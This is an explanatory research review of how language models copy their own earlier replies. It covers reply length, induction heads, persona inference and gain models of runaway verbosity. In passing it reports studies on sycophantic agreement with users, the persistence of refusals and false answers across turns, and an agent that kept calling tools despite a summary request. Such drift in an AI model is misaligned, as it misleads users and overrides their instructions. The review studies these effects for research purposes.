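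GPT-5 also saw the reasoning that the three open models wrote before their answers, so a model could lose a comparison for rambling in text that users may never read. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge only the final answers, the comparison between full history and placeholders was broadly the same, but they did not repeat this check for summaries. If the 25% figure also counts reasoning, some of the saving was in text that users may never read.

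A more serious limit for the study of feedback is that the main experiment did not feed the model's own replies back to it. The past replies in the context were recorded ones from GPT-4 and other commercial models, labeled as the assistant's. When Qwen3-4B wrote a long reply in round 3, the context for round 4 contained the recorded reply instead. The 25% is therefore the effect of a given history on the next reply. It does not show whether the excess builds up over several rounds.

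Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model read its own replies. For Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the full history still beat placeholders on quality. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the full history won when it contained the recorded replies, but placeholders won when it contained the models' own. This suggests that these two models did worse with their own replies in the history than with GPT-4's. The most likely reason is that their replies contained more mistakes, though their own phrasing may also be easier for them to continue. The evidence for this reversal is weaker for the DeepSeek model, because the full history had a slight lead when GPT-5 saw only the final answers.

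In another test, a user gave models 103 arithmetic problems piece by piece. Replacing the models' earlier replies with placeholders partly restored their accuracy. In one problem, John cuts planks from an 80-foot tree and sells them. When Qwen3-4B learned the height, it assumed that the tree was a cylinder ten inches wide and calculated its volume. It carried the invented figure through four more replies and arrived at $97.80. With placeholders, it divided up the trunk's length and got the right answer, $96.

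In this closed loop, the model's own text lowered its accuracy. The versions with self-written histories did not include summaries, so there is no result comparable to the 25% reduction in length for a model that reads its own replies round after round.

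## What does one over-long reply do to the replies after it?

One over-long reply probably makes the next few replies longer, with the effect shrinking as the conversation goes on. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The nearest experiments either changed several past replies at once or changed one and measured task scores instead of length.

### A simple model

Suppose a model normally answers in 150 words, but its first reply runs to 600, an excess of 450 words. Suppose also that the gain, the fraction of a deviation in past replies that carries over to the next reply, is 0.5.

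The result depends on which past replies the model follows. If only the last reply counts, each excess is half the one before:

eₙ₊₁ = g × eₙ,

where eₙ is the excess of reply n and g is the gain. The replies after the long one are then 225, 112.5, 56 and 28 words over normal.

If the average of all past replies counts, the formula is

eₙ₊₁ = g × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

The second reply is again 225 words over. The third is 169 words over, which is half the average excess of the first two, (450 + 225) / 2 = 337.5. The fourth is 141 words over, half the average of the first three, (450 + 225 + 169) / 3 = 281. The same calculation puts the fifth 123 words over.

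| Replies after the long one | Excess if only the last reply counts | Excess if all past replies count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 225 |
| 2 | 112.5 | 169 |
| 3 | 56 | 141 |
| 4 | 28 | 123 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 79 |

The long reply adds a total of about 450 words to the ten later replies if each reply's length is influenced only by the one before it, and about 1,215 words if it is influenced by the average of all earlier replies. With averaging, the excess per reply takes about 80 replies to fall to 28 words, because the average continues to include the long reply and also includes the replies it lengthened.

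If models average over their history, a long reply has the most effect at the start of a conversation. When nine normal replies come before the 600-word one, the next reply is only 0.5 × 450 / 10 = 22.5 words longer than normal. If only the last reply counts, the next one is 225 words longer than normal no matter when the long reply comes.

The gain of 0.5 is an assumption, and so is the need for 150 words per request. The calculation also leaves out any constant bias toward long replies. Without that bias, the excess always shrinks when the gain is below 1.

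### How large the gain might be

The closest measurement concerns models' reasoning before an answer, not the answers themselves. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (Hristov, 2026) tested six open models on multi-step planning tasks. In one, the model chooses a rescue plan within limits on cost and risk while software tools return new data. After three steps, Hristov continued each task twice, once from a history with the model's original reasoning and once from a history in which GPT-5.6 Sol had shortened that reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to keep every relevant fact, doubt and intended action. The six models received no instruction to be brief.

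The later reasoning was shorter in 151 of 172 comparisons, with a median reduction of 32%. On the first step after the rewrite, the median reduction was 20%. The rewriting instructions for most of the models asked for half the original length or less, and one published example was cut by 73%, from 152 words to 41. If the rewrites typically halved the old reasoning, a 20% reduction would mean a gain of about 0.4. If they typically cut 73%, the gain would be about 0.27. This rough calculation suggests that 0.5 is a little high for these models but not absurd.

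Rewording alone does not seem to explain the effect. When paraphrases kept the reasoning at about its original length, later reasoning grew by a median of only 0.7%. However, correct final answers fell from 68 of 69 to 59 of 69, so the paraphrases evidently damaged something, which weakens this control. A comparison of four increasingly terse styles is consistent with the main result. The median reductions were 24.5%, 27.0%, 30.1% and 37.4%, although only 6 of the 30 individual sets of runs followed that order throughout.

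In the first two language models tested, total reasoning fell by 8.8% on the first step after the rewrite and by 56.1% on the third, so the effect grew where the simple model predicts it would fade. This may be because a model can drop more reasoning on some steps than on others. In a separate coding test, DeepSeek V4 Flash already had a candidate program and its test results by the final step, and its median reasoning on that step fell from 489 tokens to 12 in the successful runs. Much of the dropped reasoning was probably rechecking. A single constant gain is therefore too simple, at least for reasoning.

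The sample was also selective, since only 58 of 72 histories passed the checks, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own rewrites. More importantly here, Hristov shortened all the earlier reasoning at once, so we cannot tell from the results whether the last block matters more than the others.

### The last reply or the whole history

*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) provides evidence that earlier replies influence later ones, though for style in general and not for length. One model wrote the first four replies of a conversation, and a different model wrote the rest. Tian trained classifiers to recognize which model had written a text, then measured how far the second model's replies moved toward the first model's style. The average shift was 6.52 on a log-odds scale, equivalent to a nearly 700-fold increase in the odds in favor of the first model.

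To find out how much of this shift came from the last of the four replies, Tian rewrote the other three in the second model's own style. For models that Tian ran locally, the last reply accounted for 32% of the shift by the main classifier and 21% by a simpler one. For models reached through commercial services, the estimates were 41% and 37%, but Tian's preregistered test did not confirm the prediction for that group. These estimates are much closer to the 25% expected if all four replies counted equally than to the 100% expected if only the last one counted.

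The shift dropped within one or two turns of the handoff but stayed above zero up to turn 12. It could have lasted because the second model could still read the four old replies, and also because it could read its own replies, which had already picked up some of their style. Tian tested this by replacing the old replies after the handoff with restatements in the second model's own style. For the local models, that removed most of the lasting shift, so most of it came directly from the old replies and less came from the model copying its own. If length works the same way, a 600-word reply will keep affecting a conversation mainly because the model can still read it.

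The size of the shift also varied widely between models. When a locally run model wrote the opening, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved toward its style by 3.98 and GPT-6.1 Sol by only 0.21. Local models that continued a conversation moved by 6.8 to 12.9. The shift was weaker, at 1.48, when the conversation changed to an unrelated task, and weaker still for most pairs that included a local model. A single gain is therefore unlikely to hold for every model and conversation.

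Some of the classifiers used length as a feature, but Tian did not report it separately. Four replies by another model are also a larger disturbance than one long reply by the same model.

### Replacing every past reply

The largest experiment on a model's own past replies measured task scores. Li and colleagues gave five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B) 627 instructions covering six tasks, including arithmetic, code and summaries. They revealed each instruction piece by piece, as Laban and Hayashi had done. Then they replayed each finished conversation with the same user messages, but replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged". The model wrote its final reply again, and they scored it. They call this neutralization.

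Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041) is small but probably real. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by .223 on issuing commands to software tools but fell by .133 on writing code, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2's average score fell by .149 across all tasks.

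On tasks graded only as pass or fail, neutralization turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. Some of these results would probably have changed if the model had simply answered again, because the runs were not fully repeatable even at temperature 0.

Replacing each reply with one word also makes the context much shorter, which might help by itself. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" in 264 of the conversations until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by .068 with these long replacements and by .069 with the short ones. The improvement therefore came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the context.

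That conclusion does not carry over to verbosity, because three hundred repetitions of one word are not a long answer that a model could imitate.

### Changing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also changed one reply at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery, because neutralizing the whole history cannot show what a single reply does. They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", left everything before it alone, and had the model regenerate all later replies to the recorded user messages. This design suits the study of a precedent effect because an edit could influence the final reply through several new replies in between.

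They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse when given the instruction in pieces than when given it all at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one edit improved the final score. Editing made no difference at 57.6% of the positions tested, improved the score at 31.5% and lowered it at 10.8%. (These shares give each conversation equal weight.) Many of the conversations therefore contained a reply that it would have been better to remove, but most individual replies did no measurable harm.

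The 63.7% figure is less impressive than it looks because of how the conversations were selected. The 237 conversations came from 977 that all showed a clear drop in score. Pass-or-fail tasks supplied 157 of the 237, and all 157 had failed, so an edit could only help them or do nothing. The 10.8% of edits that did harm must therefore all come from the tasks with graded scores, and the study gives little evidence of how often the same edit would spoil a conversation that was going well.

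Each conversation also had several chances to improve, with 1,440 valid edits in total, or about six per conversation. Of the 157 failed conversations, 76 (48.4%) passed after at least one edit. If the edits did nothing, but each replay had a 10% chance of passing because the output is partly random, the chance of at least one pass in six replays would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. This doesn't show that the edits did nothing, and 10% may be too high at temperature 0. But Li and colleagues report no replays of unedited conversations, which we would need to rule out chance as the explanation.

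The helpful edits were also concentrated in certain conversations. If each edit had an independent 31.5% chance of helping, about 90% of conversations with six edits would have had at least one success, but only 64% did. Some conversations evidently improved after almost any edit, while others did not improve after any. In those that improved easily, making any change may matter more than the particular reply.

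The results on position, which are useful for the simple model, show almost no correlation (−.005) between the effect and the distance from the edited reply to the final message. If only the last reply counted, edits near the end should have mattered more. The flat result fits better with a model that uses its whole history, as Tian's figures also suggest. For task scores, though, it could also be explained by a wrong assumption in the first reply, which can ruin an answer however many turns follow. Nothing comparable makes the length of a first reply matter for an answer on a new subject.

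### Precedents that help

The same tendency can be useful. If an earlier reply does what the user asked, copying it helps the model keep doing so.

*Audio MultiChallenge*, the benchmark for spoken conversation, has suggestive evidence for this. Models' scores for following an instruction from early in the conversation, such as a rule about style or a role to play, stayed steady or improved in conversations with more recorded speech from the user. But their scores for staying consistent with their own earlier statements fell from 33.3% with up to a minute of user speech to 20.0% with three to five minutes.

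*Audio MultiChallenge* attributes the steady scores to its test method. Each model writes only the last reply in a prewritten conversation. Reviewers had checked that the earlier replies followed the instruction, so a longer conversation can contain more correct examples to imitate. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark did not test it. A direct test would replace the correct replies with ones that break the instruction and measure whether scores fall.

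If a short reply also sets a precedent, a concise first answer could keep a conversation concise. In the simple model, a first reply of 50 words instead of 150 makes the next one 50 words shorter than normal. Hristov's results are encouraging because they show reasoning getting shorter after shorter examples. But a short precedent can be wrong for the next request. A user who gets one-line answers to three factual questions and then asks for an explanation of a contract needs a longer reply.

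### Precedent against instruction

A user who gets a 600-word reply can ask for shorter ones. Whether that works depends on how strongly the request influences the model compared with the long replies already in the conversation.

JetBrains' *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction* describes a case where a model didn't follow a new instruction. Denis Domanskii, an engineer at the programming-tools company, was testing an agent on a bug in a public code library. After about 100 messages, most of them calls to software tools and the results, the conversation was nearing its maximum size. The software prompted the model to state the key facts so that they could replace the history, but the model made another tool call instead.

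Domanskii then sent the summary request with an empty list of tools, and the model called a tool anyway. He moved the request into the system instructions, and the model still called a tool. In one attempt it did write a summary, but inside a command to save it in a file called summary.txt. Finally, he kept the request in the system instructions and pasted the whole history into a single user message, with tags around each old call and result, and this worked immediately.

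His explanation is that 100 examples of answering with a tool call outweighed the request for something else. The repair supports this, because the model could still read the same material but no longer saw it as a series of its own turns. However, this is one engineer's account of one agent, with no count of successes and failures. It concerns the form of replies rather than their length, and a hundred consistent examples are a far stronger precedent than one long answer. Developers also train agents to keep using tools until a task is finished, which may have added to the effect.

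The case is unusual because the model didn't follow the latest instruction. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed two conflicting instructions inside realistic documents and tool results, and models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and thinking mode. So a later request usually has an advantage over an earlier one, but the JetBrains request conflicted with repeated behavior instead. According to *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Camassa and Shiller (2026) found that models can switch from following an instruction to following a pattern after repeated examples that contradict the instruction. They also found that standard tests of ability do not predict well which models are susceptible.

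The most relevant experiment on length is in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which asked 19 models to bring a text to an exact word count while keeping certain words or phrases in it. After each failed draft, software gave the model the current count, the target, and the number of words to add or remove, for up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.6% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, against 30.0% for Qwen3 32B and 1.5% for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B.

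When models failed at this and two other kinds of writing task, they often repeated an earlier draft exactly, even though they had just received feedback on what was wrong with it. Jiang and colleagues then removed the earlier dialogue and kept only the current draft and its feedback. This substantially changed how often models stopped repeating drafts, so earlier drafts do affect the next edit, but it did not reliably improve the models' final success.

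A model can fail to shorten its reply on request even when its earlier replies were not long. In single revisions of a fixed draft, one Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged for requests ranging from removing ten words to adding twenty. For the strongest models, the results suggest that a clear word limit can work even after long replies. A vaguer request, such as "keep it brief", gives the model more room to be guided by its last few answers, but this experiment did not test one.

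### The missing experiment

A direct test would insert either a long or a short version of the same reply into a conversation, then measure the length of the next ten replies. None of the experiments so far does this. Huang and colleagues compared full histories with reduced ones, but they did not vary the length of a single earlier reply.

The test could start from conversations in which at least ten user messages follow the chosen reply and make sense without it, such as new requests on other subjects. A message like "expand on your second point" would not work because it refers to the reply. The experimenter then prepares two versions of the chosen reply, one of 600 words and one of 150. After each version, the model answers the same ten user messages in order, and each answer goes into the context for the next.

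Keeping the content equal is hard. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of how well reward models adapt to people's preferences, includes a prompt for turning one text into a verbose and a concise version with the same meaning. But the prompt asks for the verbose version to be "more detailed, expanded, and comprehensive", which could add new facts. It would be safer to write the short version first and lengthen it with restatements, a heading and a closing offer of help. Someone other than the writer should then check that every fact appears in both. The model under test should write both versions, because Tian's results show that a model also picks up another model's style.

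A third history would keep the 150-word reply and add 450 words of unrelated text to an earlier user message. If later replies also get longer, the cause is the length of the context, not the precedent of a long reply.

For each of the ten positions, the result is the average length after the 600-word reply minus the average length after the 150-word one. Dividing the first difference by 450 gives the gain. The tenth difference shows whether the length of a reply depends on only the reply before it or on the average of all earlier replies. With a gain of 0.5, the tenth difference should be close to zero if only the last reply matters and about 79 words if the model averages them all. Repeating the test with the long reply later in the conversation would check this, since averaging predicts a much smaller effect there.

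Another useful test would be to delete the inserted reply after the model has answered once. If the next replies immediately return to normal length, the inserted reply had its effect mainly because it was still in the context. If they stay long, the model's first new reply is keeping them long, and the loop can continue without the inserted reply.

The test needs many runs because reply lengths vary widely around a typical value (about 561 tokens in *ThoughtTrace*). Comparing replies to the same message removes only the variation caused by different requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d words at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 15.7 × (σ / d)² runs with each history, where σ is the standard deviation of reply length in words. If σ is 100 words, four runs are enough to detect a difference of 225 words, but detecting a difference of 79 words takes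 about 25 runs, and 28 words takes 200. These numbers are for a single conversation, and a general result would need dozens of conversations and several models.

An easier first test may be possible with existing material. Li and colleagues have released their code and data, and Turn Surgery already changes one reply and has the model write the later ones. Counting the words in those later replies would show whether removing a long reply shortens them more than removing a short one. This would be only a first indication, because replacing a reply with "Acknowledged" removes its content along with its length, and the experiment capped every reply at 1,000 tokens.

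## Why does a model copy what it has already said?

Nobody has established why models copy their earlier replies, but there are four plausible explanations. Some parts of the network specialize in repeating text. A model may also treat its earlier replies as examples to follow, or as evidence of what kind of assistant is speaking. Finally, it may give extra weight to any text labeled as the assistant's. All four explanations can be true at once, because the parts that repeat text may also produce the other three effects. Most of the evidence concerns repeated sentences, quiz answers and moves in games, and almost nobody has tested what each explanation implies for the length of replies.

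### Circuits that copy

Before a language model predicts a token, components called attention heads gather information from the text so far. Each head gives every token in that text a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. If an earlier reply ended with "I hope this helps" and the new reply has reached "I hope this", an induction head makes "helps" more likely to come next.

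1. In an earlier layer, another head has already recorded at each token which token came before it. The record at the old "helps" is "this".
2. The induction head searches for records that match the current token, "this".
3. It finds the old "helps" and gives it a large weight.
4. This raises the probability that the next token is "helps".

Once the software adds "helps", the same steps run again for the next token, so one match can lead the model to copy a whole sentence.

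Xu and colleagues, also in 2022, found that repeated sentences reinforce themselves. The more often a sentence has appeared in the context, the more likely the model is to write it again. The arithmetic of attention suggests one reason. If k earlier tokens match, each with a weight of m before scaling, and n other tokens each have a weight of 1, the matching tokens receive this share of the head's attention:

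k × m / (k × m + n)

With the invented values m = 50 and n = 1,000, one match receives 4.8%, two receive 9.1%, five receive 20% and twenty receive 50%. Each repetition makes the next more likely, but by less than the one before.

More recent research connects the two findings. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Crosbie and Shutova (2025) blocked the attention of induction heads and found that models depend on them to learn from examples in a prompt. Doan and colleagues (2025) found neurons that amplify the copying signal from these heads. In the worst case, the heads outweigh the rest of the network, and the model assigns nearly all probability to continuing the pattern. But induction heads don't explain all repetition, since Mahaut and Franzon, in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), found two separate mechanisms behind it.

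Researchers also disagree about where repetition comes from. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts theories that it comes from repetition in the training text with theories that it is a property of the trained network. The two explanations may be related. The same paper cites Aoyama and Wilcox (2026), who found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form at all. The dispute concerns loops that appear when software always picks the most probable text. Chat software usually adds some randomness, which makes exact loops rarer.

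If copying makes a model verbose, its later replies should reuse words from earlier ones. When the subject stays the same, the model can restate most of a long reply, as in the RMSProp conversation from Huang and colleagues. When the subject changes, it can reuse only the stock phrases and layout, so a 600-word reply about tax should do little to lengthen an answer about Mars. Lists are an exception because each new bullet point adds another example of a line break followed by a bullet, which makes another bullet more likely whatever the subject. Qwen3-4B's run of more than 50 items beginning with "Also" looks like this kind of loop within a single reply.

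### Old replies as examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, a model will usually translate a fourth without being told to. A chat history has the same form, with alternating requests and replies, and nothing in it marks the replies as a record rather than examples to follow. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan et al.) proposes that this is why models imitate their own replies, including the bad ones.

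Their main evidence is a pattern in the attention weights. When a model writes the i-th token of a new reply, it attends strongly to the tokens around the i-th position in its earlier replies. On a chart with the new reply along one side and the old replies along the other, these weights form diagonal lines. To measure the pattern, Wan and colleagues took the weights from the network's final layer, averaged them over all the heads and added up those near the diagonal. For a new reply of n tokens, their diagonal ratio can be written as

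D = (1/n) × Σ a(i, k, j), summed over all i, k and j with |j − i| ≤ 5,

where a(i, k, j) is the weight that token i of the new reply gives to token j of earlier reply k. For token 20, the sum covers tokens 15 to 25 of every earlier reply.

Wan and colleagues also found that attention to the model's past replies grew steadily as the history got longer, while attention to the user's messages stayed about level. (In these agent tasks, the "user" is mostly software that reports the result of each move.) Both kinds of text accumulate during a conversation, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain why only the model's replies gained attention.

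The diagonal is less impressive than it looks, because a window of 11 tokens covers much of a short reply. If the old and new replies are both 20 tokens long, a model that spread its attention evenly over the old reply would put nearly half of that attention inside the window. With 100-token replies, it would put about 11% there. Agents also tend to follow a fixed template, so the same positions in different replies often hold the same words.

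Attention weights also can't prove that old text causes imitation. A head can give a token a large weight and still pass on information that barely changes the output. In one of the paper's illustrations, from a maze, the diagonal was strong even though the replies varied, so a model can attend in this way without copying. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation, but they report that after they trained Qwen3-8B to prefer moves chosen from a shorter history, diagonal attention fell by more than attention to past replies in general, and scores rose. This fits their explanation, but training can change many things at once. A more convincing test would be to block the diagonal attention in an unchanged model and see whether the imitation stops.

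Another experiment by Wan and colleagues gives better evidence of imitation because it changed the history directly. An agent always started from the same place in a maze, but its history contained four planted moves, either a direct route (left, left, up, up) or pointless pacing (right, left, right, left). Agents with the pacing in their history did much worse over the next 60 steps, even when the software kept only the last six rounds and the planted moves soon dropped out of the context. The pacing agents with this six-round limit scored 3.1, against 32.8 for agents whose software periodically cleared nearly all of the history.

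The agents had apparently repeated the pacing in their own moves before the planted moves disappeared. Tian, by contrast, found that most of a lasting shift in style came directly from the old replies. Mazes may be a special case, though, because an agent that paces back and forth keeps returning to the same squares, where it has the same reasons to make the same moves, with or without examples.

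The diagonal pattern also suggests how length could carry over from one reply to the next, although Wan and colleagues measured task scores, not length. Suppose every earlier reply is 400 tokens long. At token 200 of the new reply, the matching region of the earlier replies contains ordinary text, but at token 400 it contains the marker that ends the assistant's turn, so a model that follows the matching region should tend to stop there too. If this is right, five replies of 400 tokens should affect the new reply's length more strongly than five replies that average 400 but range from 50 to 750.

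Examples also show how replies relate to requests. If the history contains short answers to simple questions and long answers to difficult ones, a model that learns from examples should answer the next simple question briefly. A model that only follows the average length of its past replies would write a medium-length answer. The effect of one long reply should therefore depend heavily on what the user asked for.

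### Evidence of character

A model may also use the history to infer who is speaking. Its training text comes from many kinds of writer, and to predict what a writer will say next, it helps to know what kind of writer it is. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that models learn from examples in roughly this way, through Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each possibility as evidence arrives. In a chat, the probability that the assistant has character c after t replies would be

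P(c | r₁, …, rₜ) ∝ P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × … × P(rₜ | c),

where P(c) is the probability of that character before the first reply, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose only two characters are possible, a concise assistant whose answers average 10 words and a wordy one whose answers average 90. The wordy character starts with a probability of 20%, and it is four times as likely as the concise one to give a long answer. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how the evidence adds up.

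| Long replies so far | Probability of the wordy character | Expected length of the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26 words |
| 1 | 50% | 50 words |
| 2 | 80% | 74 words |
| 3 | 94% | 85 words |

The expected length rises with each long reply, but it can't pass 90 words, because each one only raises the probability the model gives to a character it has already learned. Inference about character can therefore explain why replies drift toward a wordy style, but not why they would keep growing after that.

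The effect of a long reply depends heavily on the starting probabilities. *what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues (2026). On this theory, a model first learns to play many characters, and later chatbot training makes the helpful assistant by far the most likely one. If an unusual character starts at 0.1% instead of 20%, the same long reply raises it only to 0.4%. Strong training of this kind could be why GPT-6.1 Sol barely moved toward another model's style in Tian's experiment. It would not make replies concise, though, because the usual assistant already tends to use bullet points and polished explanations.

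In the essay's informal tests, models continued the user's message instead of the assistant's. Given the start of a message in broken English, Qwen 3 32B continued in slightly more polished broken English. Gemma 4 31B tended either to repeat one word endlessly or to start writing as the assistant. These are only a few samples, but the Qwen result suggests that a model can maintain the traits of any speaker in the transcript, not only its own.

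There is better evidence that models weigh text by its source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested models on prompts in which a user and a separate source each endorsed a different wrong answer. When models changed their answers, they favored whichever party the prompt presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin. They also appeared equally likely to adopt the user's mistake whether or not the user would see the answer. These results look more like inference from evidence than politeness. But the experiment tested how models treat other people's claims, so it supports an inference about the model's own character only by analogy.

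Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether three behaviors persist from one reply to the next: refusing a request, agreeing with the user's stated view and giving false answers. For each behavior, they estimated the probability that a reply showing it is followed by another that does, and the probability that a reply without it is followed by another without it. The two probabilities add up to 1 if the previous reply makes no difference.

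| Behavior | Sum of the two probabilities |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 |
| Agreement with the user | 1.14 and 1.33 |
| False answers | 1.12 and 1.13 |

Each behavior has two values because Simhi and colleagues tested it on two sets of questions. Each value is an average over three open models. Subtracting 1 from a value gives a number similar to the gain for reply length. On one set of questions, for instance, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after any other reply, a difference of 0.57.

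These numbers probably overstate the influence of the history. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other to keep conversations coherent, and a model that refuses one question about explosives is likely to refuse the next regardless of its earlier replies. When they shuffled the topics, the carry-over weakened. This could mean that a model stays consistent with its earlier replies only while the subject stays the same, or just that neighboring questions no longer called for the same kind of response. Keeping the questions in order but replacing the earlier replies would distinguish between these explanations.

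Simhi and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity at the start of replies with and without each behavior. The angle between the two average states was largest for refusal (34 to 67 degrees) and smallest for false answers (6 to 14 degrees). Across models and sets of questions, wider angles were associated with more persistence (a rank correlation of 0.78). They suggest that a wide angle traps the model in its current state. But refusal is the most clear-cut of the three behaviors and depends strongly on the question, which could produce both the wide angle and the persistence.

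If a model stays verbose because it infers the assistant's character from earlier replies, two effects should distinguish this explanation from others. A long reply should also make later replies more formal, more hedged and more likely to end with an offer of help, if those traits usually go with length. And a long reply that the user asked for should have little effect on later ones, because a concise assistant would have written it too.

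### The assistant's label

A model may copy its earlier replies partly because they are labeled as the assistant's. Chatbot training usually grades only the text in the assistant's turns, so the model is often trained to continue from earlier text with that label. It could learn to rely on that text more than on the same words with a different label.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used 78 moral dilemmas to test whether a model favors a position more when told the position is its own. The model first gave its opinion on a seven-point scale, then saw the dilemma again with a different position attributed to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. GPT-4o came to favor the planted position 91% of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and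 49%. A follow-up test with different wordings traced the effect mainly to the word "your" in "your previous answer".

Five other models were much less susceptible. The gap between an answer presented as their own earlier one and an answer presented as another AI's ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. Wang and Koch call these the newer models, although they include Phi-4, which the paper elsewhere groups with the older ones. The gap was in the same direction for all five, so presenting an answer as the model's own still had some effect.

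*Who Flips?* (2026) reports a similar effect for arguments against a model's answer. Seven models changed their answers more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself in an earlier session than when the same argument was anonymous. The average difference was 7.1 percentage points.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, made a more exact comparison and found no effect from presenting text as the model's own. Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions, then saw each question again with a note claiming that a wrong option was correct. On questions the model got right only some of the time, it abandoned 27.6% of its correct answers with the note, compared with 5.2% without it. Ni then put the model's original reasoning and answer into the context before the note. This reduced the note's effect by 22.3 percentage points when the text appeared as the model's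 own turn, and by 22.2 points when the user's message quoted it as another participant's solution.

The text had the same effect when it was wrong. A note with the correct answer fixed 80.2% of the model's mistakes when the earlier reasoning was absent, but only 23.3% when that reasoning was in the context as the model's own turn. The speaker's identity also affected the model. In a related experiment, a false claim from a professor or the session's organizer misled it about 10 percentage points more often than the same claim from another participant.

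These results conflict less than they seem to. The dilemmas from Wang and Koch had no correct answer, and the planted position came without a reason, so the only reason to favor it was who had supposedly held it. Ni's model could read a complete argument and judge it on its merits. Ni's experiment also could not rule out a five-point difference between the two labels, which is not far below the average effect in *Who Flips?*. None of these studies measured length, and two of the three expressed ownership in words rather than through the role marker.

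The format did seem to matter for the JetBrains agent, which ignored requests for a summary until Domanskii moved its whole history into a single user message. But that change also removed the alternating turns that make old replies look like examples. It would have disrupted copying too, because the marker that opens each assistant turn is a token that an induction head can match to find how earlier replies began. The label would then matter even if the model had no notion that those replies were its own.

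If the label matters for length, a long answer should lengthen later replies more when it appears in an assistant's turn than when a user quotes it. But wordiness may not depend on the label alone. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several studies in which models playing the user still wrote long, polite messages full of explanation, so the assistant's habits evidently spread to turns with a different label.

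### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter could test all four explanations by putting the same 600-word reply into a conversation in several ways. The table shows whether each explanation, taken alone, predicts that each change would weaken the reply's effect on the length of later replies.

| Change | Copied wording | Examples | Character | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the reply but keep its length and layout | Yes | No | No | No |
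| Have the user ask for a detailed answer first | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| State that a different assistant wrote the reply | No | No | Yes | No |
| Quote the reply in a user message | Slightly | Slightly | Yes | Yes |

Hristov's paraphrases come closest to the rewording test, and they barely changed the length of later reasoning. This is evidence that length doesn't carry over mainly through copied wording, at least in reasoning. Ni's comparison corresponds to the quotation test. It supports copying and examples over the other two explanations, but the evidence is about answers, not length.

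The 25% reduction that Huang and colleagues found doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A one-sentence summary keeps the same label, but it removes the old wording, gives the model a short example and makes the assistant look concise all at once.

Nobody appears to have tried the experiment with one long reply when the user asks for detail first. This would be easy to add, since only the request before the long reply would change. If later replies were just as long with or without the request for detail, neither examples nor character could be the main explanation. If they were shorter after the request, a second test could separate those two explanations by giving the model a short reply in a wordy assistant's style, with a heading, several hedges and a closing offer of help. This reply should keep later replies short if it works as an example, but make them longer if it works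 as evidence of character.

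## When does a small bias run away, and when does it settle?

A small bias settles when the gain is below 1, because each new reply repeats only part of the excess in earlier ones. At a gain of 1 or more, the bias grows until something outside the loop stops it. Published experiments on refusals, false answers and reasoning suggest gains below 1, so most habits probably level off, though some may do so well above where they started. For reply length, the evidence is only good enough for a rough estimate of the gain.

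### The resting point

The simple model of one 600-word reply left out any constant bias toward long answers. Suppose now that training adds b words to every reply, whatever the history contains. If only the last reply counts, the excess is

eₙ₊₁ = g × eₙ + b,

where g is the gain. The excess stops changing when e = g × e + b, which gives

e = b / (1 − g).

Replies therefore settle at the normal length plus b / (1 − g).

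With a normal length of 150 words, a push of 30 words and a gain of 0.8, the first reply is 180 words long, since it has no earlier reply to copy. The second carries over another 0.8 × 30 = 24 words, for a total of 204. The third is 223 words and the tenth is 284. Reply length settles at 150 + 30 / 0.2 = 300 words, twice the normal length, although the push alone would add only 20%.

A bias can therefore grow a great deal and still settle. The loop multiplies the push by 2 at a gain of 0.5, by 5 at 0.8 and by 20 at 0.95. Small differences in gain matter most when it is close to 1. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the resting point from 450 words to 750.

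At a gain of exactly 1, reply length never settles, and each reply is 30 words longer than the one before. Above 1, the growth accelerates. With a gain of 1.2, the tenth reply is 929 words long and the twentieth is about 5,750.

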